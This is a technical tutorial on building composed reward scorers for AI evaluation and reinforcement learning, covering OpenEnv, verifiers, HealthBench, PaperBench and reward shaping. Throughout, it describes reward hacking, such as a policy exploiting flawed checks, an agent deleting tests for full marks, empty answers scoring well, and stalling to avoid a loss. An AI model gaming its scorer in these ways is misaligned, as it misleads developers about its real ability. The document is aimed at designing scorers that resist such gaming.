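# Composable reward rubrics for AI evaluation: building scorers from weighted sums, gates and sequences, and testing that they reward what was intended

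## What a composed scorer is, and the example used throughout

A composed scorer is a function that grades the output of an AI system by running several smaller checks and combining their results into one number. Each check is itself a scorer that takes an answer, or the record of an agent's actions, and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. A scorer for computer programs might check whether the code compiles, what share of its tests it passes and whether its layout is tidy, and combine the three results by a fixed rule. Developers average the combined number over many tasks and report the average as a measure of how good a model is. They also use the combined number as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

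Behind the scorer stands a rubric, which is the list of criteria for a task, with their weights. A criterion is one stated requirement that an answer meets or fails, or meets to a degree. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the rubric for a prompt $x$ as a set of criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$, and the reward for an answer $y$ as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

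where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the answer's score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. This rule is a weighted sum. Shan and Shao also give a more general formula, with an unspecified function of all the criterion scores in place of the sum, and that leaves room for rules that don't average anything. A gate returns zero when a score is below a threshold and otherwise passes the score on. A sequence runs scorers in a fixed order and stops with zero at the first one that returns zero. The choice of rule matters because the same answer, with the same three results, can come out well above zero under one rule and at exactly zero under another.

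A few lines of code can check whether a program compiles, but not whether an explanation is clear. For criteria like clarity, developers use a judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer meets the criterion. The judge replies in text, so the scorer has to convert the reply into a number, and it is easy to make a mistake in this step. The worked example in *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the open-source framework OpenEnv, prompts a judge to rate clarity from 0 to 10. According to a comment in the code, the scorer then clamps the rating to the range from 0 to 1. Unlike dividing by ten, clamping turns every rating from 1 to 10 into 1.0, so an explanation rated 1 would get full marks.

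### One number, two uses

The policy is the model in training. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions; for a language model, the rule is the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common method for training a policy. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Of the 19 methods that Shan and Shao tabulate, eight use GRPO and a ninth extends it. A GRPO run therefore needs a scorer that separates better answers to a prompt from worse ones. A benchmark result depends on the average over all prompts, so a scorer can be good enough for a benchmark even if it sorts individual answers rather badly.

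Benchmark builders were already using task-specific rubrics when *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, proposed rubrics as a training reward. The OpenEnv tutorial recommends using the same scorer for both training and evaluation. This prevents people from training for one thing and measuring another, but it also removes a safeguard. If the scorer has a flaw, training can push the policy towards exploiting it, and an evaluation with the same flaw will count the result as progress. A shared scorer is therefore poorly suited to detecting reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

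OpenEnv's maintainers describe a mild case in Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). The model had to draw a pelican and a bicycle in SVG, an image format written as text instructions. It was the small Qwen3-1.7B, according to a post on a Korean developer forum, PyTorchKR's *OpenEnv, AAIF 프로젝트로 합류* (2026). Structural checks rewarded bicycle-like geometry even though the model had not learned to draw the pelican. The developers then added a judge that looked at the picture, but in that run it didn't help, because its feedback gave too little useful signal to a model that drew so poorly. This is one run with one small model, but it shows that a score can rise, and a scorer can become more elaborate, without the model learning to draw a pelican.

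### Where the pattern comes from

OpenEnv is software for building the environments in which developers train and test AI agents. An environment sets the task, carries out the agent's actions, and returns a reward and what the agent can observe. Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched the project in October 2025. Less than two months later, Darktex (2025), in *[RFC] Add RFC 004*, proposed a standard way to compute the reward. An RFC (request for comments) is a design proposal that a project opens to discussion, and Darktex is the contributor's username.

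Darktex's (2025) first draft, dated 5 December 2025, differed from what OpenEnv later shipped. It let the training system change the scorers' settings during a run, for example to shrink a weight as training went on. On 17 December Darktex renamed the proposal from "Reward Pipelines" to "Rubrics", and the revised summary omits this feature. The revised design follows PyTorch, a library many researchers use to build neural networks. PyTorch's building block is the class `nn.Module`. A programmer writes a module by defining one function, `forward`, that turns inputs into outputs. Modules can contain other modules, and each registers with its parent, so a large network is a tree whose parts the surrounding code can visit one at a time.

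OpenEnv's `Rubric` class works the same way. Its `forward` function takes the agent's action and the resulting observation and returns a number. A combination of `Rubric` objects is also a `Rubric`, so an author can put a weighted sum inside a sequence, or a gate inside a weighted sum, and still read the latest score of every part. Some subclasses wait until the end of an episode to score it, for example because a chess game has no result until it is over.

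Darktex (2026) implemented the design in a pull request of 29 January 2026, with 86 tests. These test whether the code works, for example whether parts register with their parents and whether a record of actions accumulates properly. An author can pass all 86 and still have picked the wrong checks or weights.

The tutorial gives three reasons for building the system. First, each environment author wrote reward functions in a different form, so reusing a check elsewhere meant copying and pasting it. Second, requirements like "code must compile, tests must pass, style matters a bit" were written as nested if-statements and improvised averages, and authors had no consistent way to tell which criterion had caused a low reward. Third, judges and sandboxed test runs are slow, and the framework could not run them in parallel without a common notion of a reward component.

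These are all software engineering problems, and the design does address them. Its help with tracing a low reward is limited, though, because each part keeps only its most recent score. The tutorial's evaluation script prints the mean score for a whole dataset, then prints each part's stored score as the breakdown by criterion, but that breakdown covers only the last answer. An author who wants averages per criterion has to collect the scores inside the loop or attach a hook, a small function that runs after each check.

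Darktex names four earlier projects that informed the design, and what the proposal takes from each:

- hierarchical gating, from RLTF
- rubrics with several dimensions, from Rubicon
- all-or-nothing aggregation, from AdvancedIF
- a gatekeeper mechanism, from OpenRubrics

Every item on this list except the Rubicon one is a way for a failed check to cancel credit. All-or-nothing aggregation, for instance, amounts to an all-must-hold group, a set of criteria that earns credit only if the answer meets every one. So although the weighted sum is the textbook formula, much of what OpenEnv borrowed deals with cases where adding up scores gives the wrong result.

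OpenEnv's stated purpose has since narrowed. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) reported that OpenEnv had passed to a committee of companies and was now "a protocol layer, not a reward framework". On this view, scoring rubrics belong in specialized libraries, and the committee planned a way to plug those libraries into OpenEnv. In August 2026, however, OpenEnv's *Concepts*, a guide to the framework's main ideas, still placed reward computation inside the environment, and the tutorial still presented rubrics as a core feature. On 22 October 2026, Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), a body under the Linux Foundation, and the maintainers released version 0.10.0 the same day. The documentation's front page has warned users to expect bugs and changing interfaces. Sums, gates and sequences will outlast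 any particular class name, so it makes sense to learn these operations before the syntax.

### The same job in verifiers

The verifiers library is one of the specialized libraries. Will Brown created it, and the AI company Prime Intellect develops it. Its first release came out in January 2025, well before OpenEnv existed. Prime Intellect's *Environments* documents the library's original version, in which a `Rubric` object holds a list of reward functions with a weight for each and returns their weighted sum. A function with weight 0 doesn't affect the reward and only appears in the logs. A `RubricGroup` adds up the totals of several `Rubric` objects, and a `JudgeRubric` supplies a judge. The names are easy to confuse because a `Rubric` can be a single check in OpenEnv but is a weighted collection in verifiers, while in ordinary usage a rubric is the list of criteria itself, before anyone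 has written code for it.

That version has built-in support for weighted sums. To apply a threshold, the guide's example computes a similarity score with weight 0, stores it, and adds a second function that returns 1.0 if the stored score is above 0.8. The library also groups the attempts at each task so that a training method such as GRPO can compare them. With 100 tasks and 4 attempts at each, training works on 100 groups of 4.

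Prime Intellect has since rewritten the core. The new version, described in the July 2026 launch post *verifiers v1*, splits an environment into the set of tasks, the program that attempts them and the machine the program runs on. Scoring now belongs to the task, as one or more functions that the author marks with `@vf.reward`. The company froze and deprecated the old code, and it gave the new version early support for OpenEnv environments, so the two projects now compete less than they did. Development is quick, with version 0.4.1 released on 3 November 2026, four months after the rewrite first appeared (Brown, 2026, *verifiers 0.4.1*).

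The old and new guides both open with a toy arithmetic task. In the old guide, the scorer for "What is 2+2?" gives 1.0 if the character 4 occurs anywhere in the reply, so a model that replies "14" gets full marks. This is a false positive, a wrong answer that the scorer accepts. The scorer in the newer guide, Prime Intellect's *Environments* for v1, requires the last reply to equal the expected string exactly, so "The answer is 4" gets nothing. This is a false negative, a right answer that the scorer rejects. Each toy scorer is a single simple check, with nothing combined, and each misgrades a reply that a model might well produce.

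### Five answers to one coding task

The running example takes its three scorers from OpenEnv's tutorial. The task is to write a Python function. The environment tries to compile the answer and then runs tests on it. We assume there are ten tests.

- *Compiles* is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't.
- *Tests* is the share of tests that the code passes, from 0 to 1.
- *Style* is 1.0 for tidy code and 0.6 for untidy code.

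Five answers come back.

| Answer | Compiles | Tests | Style | In words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | passes every test, untidy |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | fails one test in ten, tidy |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | fails half the tests, tidy |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | compiles, fails every test, tidy |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | does not compile, tidy |

It helps to write down how these five should rank, including any ties, before seeing a formula. Weights and thresholds tend to look reasonable on the page, and they are easiest to check against a ranking chosen beforehand.

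The pair at the top is hard to judge. A passes every test, and it may have lost its 0.4 for following Python's style guide, PEP 8, which asks for two blank lines around top-level functions. The tutorial's crude style check marks code as untidy if it has three newline characters in a row, which is what two blank lines produce. B fails one test, which could cover a rare edge case or the main thing the user wanted, and the share of tests passed is 0.9 either way. Whether B's tidiness should make up for that failure is a question of compensation, which means making up for a failed criterion by meeting others.

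The perfect style scores of D and E deserve some suspicion. An empty file compiles in Python, fails every test and has no blank lines to penalize, so it scores exactly like D. An apology in plain English doesn't compile but gets a perfect style score, so it scores like E. For a benchmark, there is a good case for giving both zero, since neither does any part of the job. Early in training, however, a policy may produce mostly code that doesn't compile, and if every answer in a group scores zero, none is above the average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Ranking D above E would reward such a policy for producing code that compiles, but it would also reward empty files.

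The zeros in the table are assessments of the code, but a scorer can also return zero because the scorer itself broke. The OpenEnv maintainers' Agentic AI Foundation post describes how one of them, Sergio Paniego, had this problem while training a model to paint watercolours. When rendering timed out or a scorer was unavailable, the system returned zero, as it would for a bad painting. Paniego changed the system to return no score in those cases and left the affected attempts out of the training group. If the compiler crashed while checking A, the best answer in the table, A would get the same results as code that never compiled, and no rule for combining the scores could separate the two.

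## Splitting the goal into criteria and writing a scorer for each

The coding example started with its three scorers already written. On a new task, an author usually has only a goal in ordinary language, such as "write a correct, readable function that runs fast enough", and has to turn it into criteria.

Each criterion should contain one requirement. "The code has clear names and helpful comments" contains two, so neither "met" nor "not met" is right for code with clear names but no comments. The scorer must also be able to judge the criterion from the information it receives. In OpenEnv's coding tutorial, the scorer receives the code, whether it compiles, how many tests it passed and how many tests there were. That isn't enough to judge whether the code is "fast enough". The author would have to pick a limit, say 100 milliseconds on a given input, and have the environment measure the running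 time and pass it to the scorer.

A good test of a criterion's wording is whether two experts working independently would reach the same verdict, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026). Anthropic also advises that the task description should make clear everything the scorer checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, showed how easily a description can leave something out. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in only one place, a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

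### HealthBench and PaperBench

OpenAI released two large rubric benchmarks in 2025, and they split their goals in quite different ways.

HealthBench grades replies to health questions. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* gives totals of 262 physicians and 48,562 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to ten points or carries a penalty, according to the news site TechRound.

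Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a reimplementation of the benchmark, works through the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. Four criteria add points: explaining why doctors prescribe insulin (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6) and recommending that she consult her doctor about doses (4). Two criteria subtract points: "Fabricates additional clinical information" (−8) and "Gives overly complex technical explanation" (−2). The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points available. A reply that meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one scores 1. A reply that meets all four but also fabricates clinical information scores 14/22, or 0.64.

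Both penalties describe an event, and "met" means that it happened. If the criterion were instead "Does not fabricate clinical information" and still carried −8, a judge would correctly mark an honest reply as meeting it, and the scorer would subtract eight points. "Overly complex" is a weaker criterion than "fabricates" because two physicians could easily disagree about whether a reply is too complex.

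*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades a much bigger output, an agent's attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, which takes human experts at least several days. The rubric for each of the 20 papers is a tree. The root requires the agent to have reproduced the paper's core contributions. The next level lists the individual contributions, and the levels below that break them into increasingly specific outcomes. The developers kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert could grade each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 of these final requirements, called leaves, and each is graded pass or fail. Every parent's score, up to the root, is the weighted average of its children's scores.

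The largest tree has 1,963 leaves, nearly a quarter of the total, and the smallest has 69. The headline result averages over papers, so each paper counts equally regardless of the size of its tree.

Each leaf has one of three types, and the type fixes which files the judge receives:

| Leaf type | What has to be true | Evidence, besides documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Code Development | the code appears to implement something correctly | source code, run script |
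| Execution | a particular computation took place | source code, run script, log |
| Result Match | the output reproduces a particular finding | run script, log, output files |

Before grading, the benchmark runs the submission's script on a fresh machine. This separates results that the code produces from results that the agent typed in. A submission with no run script gets zero on every Execution and Result Match leaf.

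Replication means matching the results, but a rubric with only Result Match leaves would give nothing to an agent that wrote most of the code and ran none of it. A rubric with only Code Development leaves could reward code that doesn't work, because nobody can reliably tell whether a large program works by reading it. Starace and colleagues did release a cheaper version that grades only the code. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on this version had a correlation of just 0.48 with scores on the full version, so grading the code alone is a poor substitute for running it.

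HealthBench's criteria are mostly independent of each other, but many PaperBench leaves depend on others. For example, a result can't match the paper's if the experiment never ran. The order of the leaves suggests these dependencies, but the tree doesn't record exactly which leaf needs which, and Starace and colleagues list this as something to improve.

PaperBench's rubrics also took a lot of human work. Two engineers drafted each one and revised it with one of the paper's original authors, over several weeks. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used a less laborious method in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a language model write 7 to 20 self-contained criteria per prompt from an expert's reference answer, as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. Starace and colleagues found that the models of early 2025 struggled to write reliable PaperBench rubrics from start to finish. That finding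 is now old. A rubric with hundreds of leaves is also hard for a person to review, whoever wrote it, and that problem may last longer.

### Choosing a kind of scorer

**Program checks** are the first choice wherever code can decide the criterion. They are fast, cheap and repeatable, although running tests needs a sandbox. They typically err by rejecting a valid answer in a form that the author didn't foresee, as with the misplaced script. When an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the program should check whether the reservation exists in the database. Even then, the author's idea of success can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure.

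**Comparison with a reference** takes almost no compute per answer, but someone has to supply a correct answer for every task. Exact matching produces false negatives. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a grading service that OpenAI is phasing out, gives the example of a model that submits `1` where the reference has `1.0`. Measures of text similarity give credit despite small differences, even when those differences change the meaning. For example, "take this with food" and "do not take this with food" share most of their words. In one of OpenAI's examples, the scorer accepts a misspelt name but requires an exact email address, which is sensible because a nearly correct email address is useless. Reference comparison suits questions whose right answers come in only a few forms, preferably after code has put numbers and dates into a standard format. It works badly for open-ended writing,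 where a good answer needn't resemble the reference.

**Judges** are for criteria that code can't decide, and they cost more to run than code. Starace and colleagues estimated that grading one PaperBench submission with OpenAI's o3-mini costs $66. An expert would take 12 hours, which comes to $1,200 at an assumed $100 an hour. Judge costs still add up in training, where a single GRPO step with 100 prompts, eight answers per prompt and ten criteria per answer takes 8,000 calls if the judge decides one criterion at a time.

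False positives are the judge errors that matter most in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, separates cases where the judge credits a criterion that stronger judges reject from faults in the rubric itself. Wolfe lists several biases behind such errors. Judges tend to favour long answers and their own output, and they do badly on problems they couldn't solve themselves. A judge may also lack the evidence. When a PaperBench submission is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten, so a requirement met in the eleventh file would look unmet.

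An author who uses a judge also has to choose between pass/fail verdicts and levels. Shan and Shao note that pass/fail verdicts are easy to combine but coarse, and they see levels with a written description for each as a middle ground. A scale from 1 to 5 without descriptions is riskier, because a judge may give nearly everything a 3. With any format, the author needs to test separately whether the judge agrees with experts.

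**Scorers of a whole episode** evaluate results that don't exist until the end, such as who won a chess game or whether a plan worked. They can use a program, a reference or a judge. They also require storing the full record and waiting for the outcome. Their typical error is misattributing credit, because a single result covers many actions. If the agent blunders but still wins the game, the blunder gets credit along with the good moves.

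### When there is nothing to measure

A scorer has to return a score in every case, including those its author didn't anticipate. If a task has no tests, the tutorial's scorer returns 0.0, the same score it gives code that fails every test. Returning 1.0 because no test failed would be worse, since an agent with access to the test folder could get full marks by deleting the tests. But returning zero also causes a problem if the task never had tests. Every answer in a GRPO group then gets the same tests score, so only the style score determines which answers training reinforces. It is better to check for missing tests when the tasks load, and to return zero only when an agent has removed them.

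The empty file is a different problem. The tutorial's style scorer is one line:

`return 1.0 if action.code.count("\n\n\n") == 0 else 0.6`

A scorer that starts from full marks and deducts only for faults gives an empty file 1.0, because an empty file can't contain any. An empty file also satisfies any criterion of the form "contains no spelling errors" or "makes no unsupported claims".

HealthBench avoids this by subtracting points for faults from points that the reply has to earn. An empty reply to the diabetes question scores 0 out of 22, while a reply that only fabricates scores lower, at −8/22, or −0.36. The reimplementation keeps negative scores for single conversations and clips only the overall average to the range from 0 to 1. Ranking an empty reply above fabrication seems right for medical advice, but the same method would be odd for code style, since an untidy program would score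 below an empty file. A simpler fix is to give style credit only if the file defines the function that the task asked for. A function that does nothing would still pass this check, so the style score also needs to depend on the tests in some way.

With judges, clamping is only one of the ways in which a scorer can misread a reply. In the version of OpenEnv's judge class from April 2026, Meta's code takes the first number in the reply and ignores any minus sign before clamping. If it finds no number, it returns 0.0 unless the author has set another default. These rules give the following scores:

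| Judge's reply | Number found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| .5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 7/10 | 7 | 1.0 |
| -1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| On a scale of 0 to 10, this is an 8 | 0 | 0.0 |
| I can't rate this | none | 0.0 |

Only the first row comes out as the judge intended, and no row raises an error. An author who looks only at average scores could miss the wrong results in the other rows.

Zero is a common default elsewhere too. OpenAI's service gives 0 when a judge's output isn't a number or when the author's Python scorer crashes, so a bug in the scorer looks like a wrong answer. PaperBench handles this better by having a second model read the judge's reply and extract the verdict, a short explanation and a flag for whether the reply contained a valid score. With that flag, the author can count failed gradings separately from failed answers, retry those gradings, and leave out any that still fail,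 as Paniego did with watercolours that didn't render.

### Scoring at the end of an episode

OpenEnv's class for delayed scoring is `TrajectoryRubric`. At each step it stores the agent's action and the resulting observation, and returns a fixed intermediate reward, normally 0. When an observation's `done` field is true, the class passes the whole record to a scoring function that the rubric's author has written, and returns the result. A second function then produces one reward per step, and the rubric's author decides how to divide the credit.

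OpenEnv's code includes a ready-made way of doing this, exponential discounting. For an episode of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, the reward for step $t$ is

$$r_t = \gamma^{\,T-1-t} R$$

where $R$ is the final score and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number from 0 to 1. With a discount of 0.9, four steps and a final score of 1, the step rewards are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A discount of 1 gives every step equal credit, and a discount of 0 gives all of it to the last step. The formula takes no account of what a step contributed. If the first move lost the game, it still gets the smallest share of the blame.

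Each of these numbers is already the discounted value of everything that follows the step, which reinforcement learning calls the return. If the training code treats them as new rewards and adds them up again, a win in four steps totals 3.44 and a win in ten totals 6.51, so training would favour slow wins.

The scale of the final score also matters. The tutorial scores a chess game as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and 1 for a win, while an example in the class's documentation uses 0, 0.5 and 1. Both scales rank finished games identically, but an unfinished game returns 0, and the scoring function never runs if `done` never becomes true. On the tutorial's scale, a losing agent therefore scores better by stalling forever than by finishing the game. A step limit that ends the episode and counts it as a loss removes that incentive. The tutorial's scale also causes a problem inside a sequence, which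 would stop after a draw but continue after a loss because it stops only at a score of exactly zero.

### Paying for progress without paying for loops

A learner that gets only a single score at the end has little to learn from, especially if it almost never succeeds. Reward shaping addresses this by rewarding progress along the way, but it has a long record of going wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal and didn't penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it touches it repeatedly instead of scoring goals.

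The same thing can happen in the coding task if the agent edits its function over many steps. Suppose it earns 0.1 whenever one more test passes and loses nothing when a test starts to fail. Once all ten tests pass, it can repeatedly break one and fix it, earning another 0.1 each time. After ten rounds, it has earned as much from breaking and fixing as from writing the function.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment without this flaw. The author first assigns each state $s$ of the task a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how far along it is. In the coding task, this could be the share of tests that pass. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

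$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount that the learner applies to future rewards. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), breaking a test costs 0.1 and fixing it pays 0.1, so the loop earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, breaking one of ten passing tests gives $0.9 \times 0.9 - 1 = -0.19$, and fixing it gives $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$. Leaving the code alone for two steps gives −0.1 each time, and after discounting the later one this also comes to −0.19. The agent gains nothing by going round the loop instead of staying put.

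This works for any route, because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The total depends only on the start, the end and the length of the episode. If the author also sets the potential of every finished state to zero, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. Ng and colleagues proved that adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best, and that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task.

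The guarantee covers only the added rewards. If the agent can raise its final score by tampering with the tests, tampering will still be the best policy after shaping. Shaping also doesn't help every training method. In GRPO, all attempts at a task start from the same state. If each attempt gets a single undiscounted total and finished states have zero potential, shaping adds the same amount to every attempt's total. Subtracting the group's average then removes that amount, so potential-based shaping can only help a method that gives credit step by step.

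## Combining scores by weighted sum

A perfect reply to the HealthBench question about insulin earns 22 points, while a perfect reply to a question with a longer list of criteria might earn 40. If developers averaged these totals, the questions with long rubrics would dominate the result, so they divide the points by the most that an answer could earn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards in medicine and three other fields, gives the standard form. Writing $s_k$ for the answer's score on criterion $k$,

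$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{k} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}\right)$$

The numerator adds the points earned and subtracts the penalties, because faults have negative weights. The denominator counts only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and commits no fault scores exactly 1. Clipping turns a negative result into 0. Its upper limit has no effect as long as every $s_k$ lies between 0 and 1.

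Dividing never changes which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, but clipping can erase the difference between them. If the scorer clips the score of each reply to the insulin question, an empty reply and one containing only fabrications both get 0, so training on those scores doesn't favor the empty reply.

Another way to handle faults is to give credit for avoiding them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, make every weight positive and set $s_k$ to 1 if the answer either meets a positive criterion or avoids a pitfall. The reward that Mahmoud and colleagues use also rises when an answer avoids a fault, and it also stays between 0 and 1. On the insulin question, the available points become 22 + 8 + 2 = 32:

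| Reply | Subtracting, unclipped | Subtracting, clipped | Crediting avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four positive criteria, no faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meets all four, but fabricates | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Only fabricates | −0.36 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Crediting avoidance adds the same ten points to every reply's total, so it always ranks replies in the same order as their unclipped totals. However, an empty reply then scores 0.31. This is harmless in GRPO, which only compares replies to the same prompt, but it would inflate a weak model's benchmark score.

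Rubric writers sometimes give a criterion the wrong sign for its wording. Gunjal and colleagues print a chemistry rubric in which one criterion requires the answer to avoid a particular mistake but has a weight of −1. The other six weights add up to 24. Under the formula above, a perfect answer would score 23/24, and the same answer with the mistake would score 1. The error didn't affect their training runs, because they replaced the printed numbers with a fixed weight for each category and gave pitfalls a positive weight.

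### Which weights put A first

In its source code, OpenEnv illustrates the `WeightedSum` class with weights of 0.7 for tests and 0.3 for style. Applied to the five coding answers, they give:

| Answer | Tests | Style | 0.7 × tests + 0.3 × style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| D | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| E | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

B fails a tenth of the tests but scores higher than A, which passes all of them. D and E get the same score because the weighted sum doesn't include whether the code compiles.

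Suppose the author decides that A should come first. Let $w$ be the weight on tests, so style gets $1-w$. A then scores $w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6 + 0.4w$, and B scores $0.9w + (1-w) = 1 - 0.1w$. A is ahead when $0.5w > 0.4$, so the test weight must be above 0.8. At 0.8 they tie at 0.92, and at 0.9 A leads 0.96 to 0.91.

More generally, if one answer is ahead by $d$ on tests and the other by $g$ on style, the answer with the better tests wins when

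$$w > \frac{g}{g+d}$$

For A and B, $g$ is 0.4 and $d$ is 0.1. If someone later expands the suite to 100 tests and B fails only one of them, $d$ falls to 0.01 and the test weight has to exceed 0.976 for A to rank first. A weight of 0.9, which put A first with the original suite, would now put B first.

With any number of criteria, ranking answer $a$ above answer $b$ requires

$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(s_k(a) - s_k(b)\big) > 0$$

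Each pair the author ranks gives one such inequality, and a handful of these together can narrow the choice of weights considerably.

They can also rule out every choice of weights. The author might prefer a tidy program that passes four tests to an untidy one that passes five, because both need a lot more work and the tidy one will be easier to fix. The gaps are again 0.1 in tests and 0.4 in style, so this preference needs a test weight below 0.8, while ranking A above B needs one above 0.8. No weight satisfies both, because passing the tenth test adds exactly as much to a weighted sum as passing the fifth. The author can fix this by adding a criterion, "passes every test". With weights of 0.5 for tests, 0.3 for style and 0.2 for the new criterion, A beats B by 0.88 to 0.75, and the tidy program beats the untidy one by 0.50 to 0.43.

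An author who wants D and E to score zero would have to give style no weight, because both have perfect style.

### Compensation

In a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds the same amount whatever else is wrong with the answer, so strength on one criterion can compensate for weakness on another. D, for example, earns 0.30 for tidiness even though its program fails every test.

OpenAI's grading service lets developers combine several graders through a formula, called a multigrader. The documentation recommends it when a correct answer depends on several things being true. Its example is a scorer that tolerates a misspelt name but not a misspelt email address, with the formula `(name + email) / 2`. A record with a perfect name and a wrong email address therefore scores 0.5, and one with the right address and a completely unrelated name scores about the same.

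Another of OpenAI's examples gives half the score for calling the right function and half for passing the right arguments. Under that formula, an agent that was supposed to look up a customer record would still get 0.5 if it called the delete function with the correct record number. The formula language also allows multiplication and `min`, either of which would reduce the score to zero for both the wrong email address and the wrong function.

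Multigraders work only in reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI's hosted training service, which the company is phasing out. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing customers cannot start new jobs there from 6 January 2027, and the evaluation platform was due to shut down on 30 November 2026. The same formulas can be written in one line in any other scorer.

Compensation is sometimes acceptable. A reader might well accept fewer comments in exchange for clearer names, and a weighted sum can express that trade. Compensation does harm when nothing else can make up for the failed criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that medical models trained on a weighted sum met more of their rubric but did worse on physicians' criteria that were kept out of training.

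### Where the weights come from

The most direct way to set weights is to have experts assign points to each criterion, as in HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues instead used four categories with fixed weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Categories are easier to assign consistently than points, but someone still has to choose the four numbers, and it isn't clear that they matter much. On a set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the model trained without category labels scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them, a difference Gunjal and colleagues consider minimal. Training on the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%, so in this experiment the choice of criteria mattered more than their category labels. Gunjal and colleagues also warn that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

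**Equal weights** save the author from choosing numbers, but the score then depends on how finely the author splits the goal. If one author writes "handles bad input" as a single criterion and another splits it into three, the second rubric gives it three times as many points. A tree like PaperBench's avoids this because the children share their parent's weight.

**Fitted weights** come from examples of which answers are better. OpenAI researchers developed an early version in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke a safety policy into yes/no statements about a reply, called propositions, and wrote rules that ranked replies by which combinations of propositions were desirable. They then fitted a safety reward that used only the propositions, to be combined with an existing reward model for helpfulness. They evaluated the combined reward and, if necessary, changed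 the fitting procedure and fitted again.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, follow the same approach and fit weights by minimising the average of

$$\max\{0,\; 1 + R_b - R_a\}$$

over pairs in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$. The loss for a pair is zero once $a$ leads by at least 1, so this is the set of inequalities from the coding example with a safety margin added. For A and B, weights of 20 for tests and 2.5 for style bring the loss to exactly zero, and dividing them by their total gives 0.89 and 0.11. Fitting needs labelled examples, and with few of them the weights may suit those examples and little else.

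**Weights that change during training** shift the reward towards whatever the policy still gets wrong. AllSpark Team's *CompoWorld* (2026) applies this to agents that work across several services, such as email, calendars and databases. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate successful examples, the agent met most of the easy criteria but seldom completed a whole task. The team therefore recalculates the weights for every group of attempts:

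$$w_k = \lambda + (1 - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of attempts in the group that meet criterion $k$, and $\lambda$ is a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments, that keeps every weight above zero. The reward is the weighted sum divided by the total weight. Suppose seven attempts out of eight update a customer's record and one sends the required notification. The record update gets a weight of 0.135 and the notification gets 0.885. An attempt that only updates the record scores 0.13, and one that only sends the notification scores 0.87. With equal weights, both would score 0.5.

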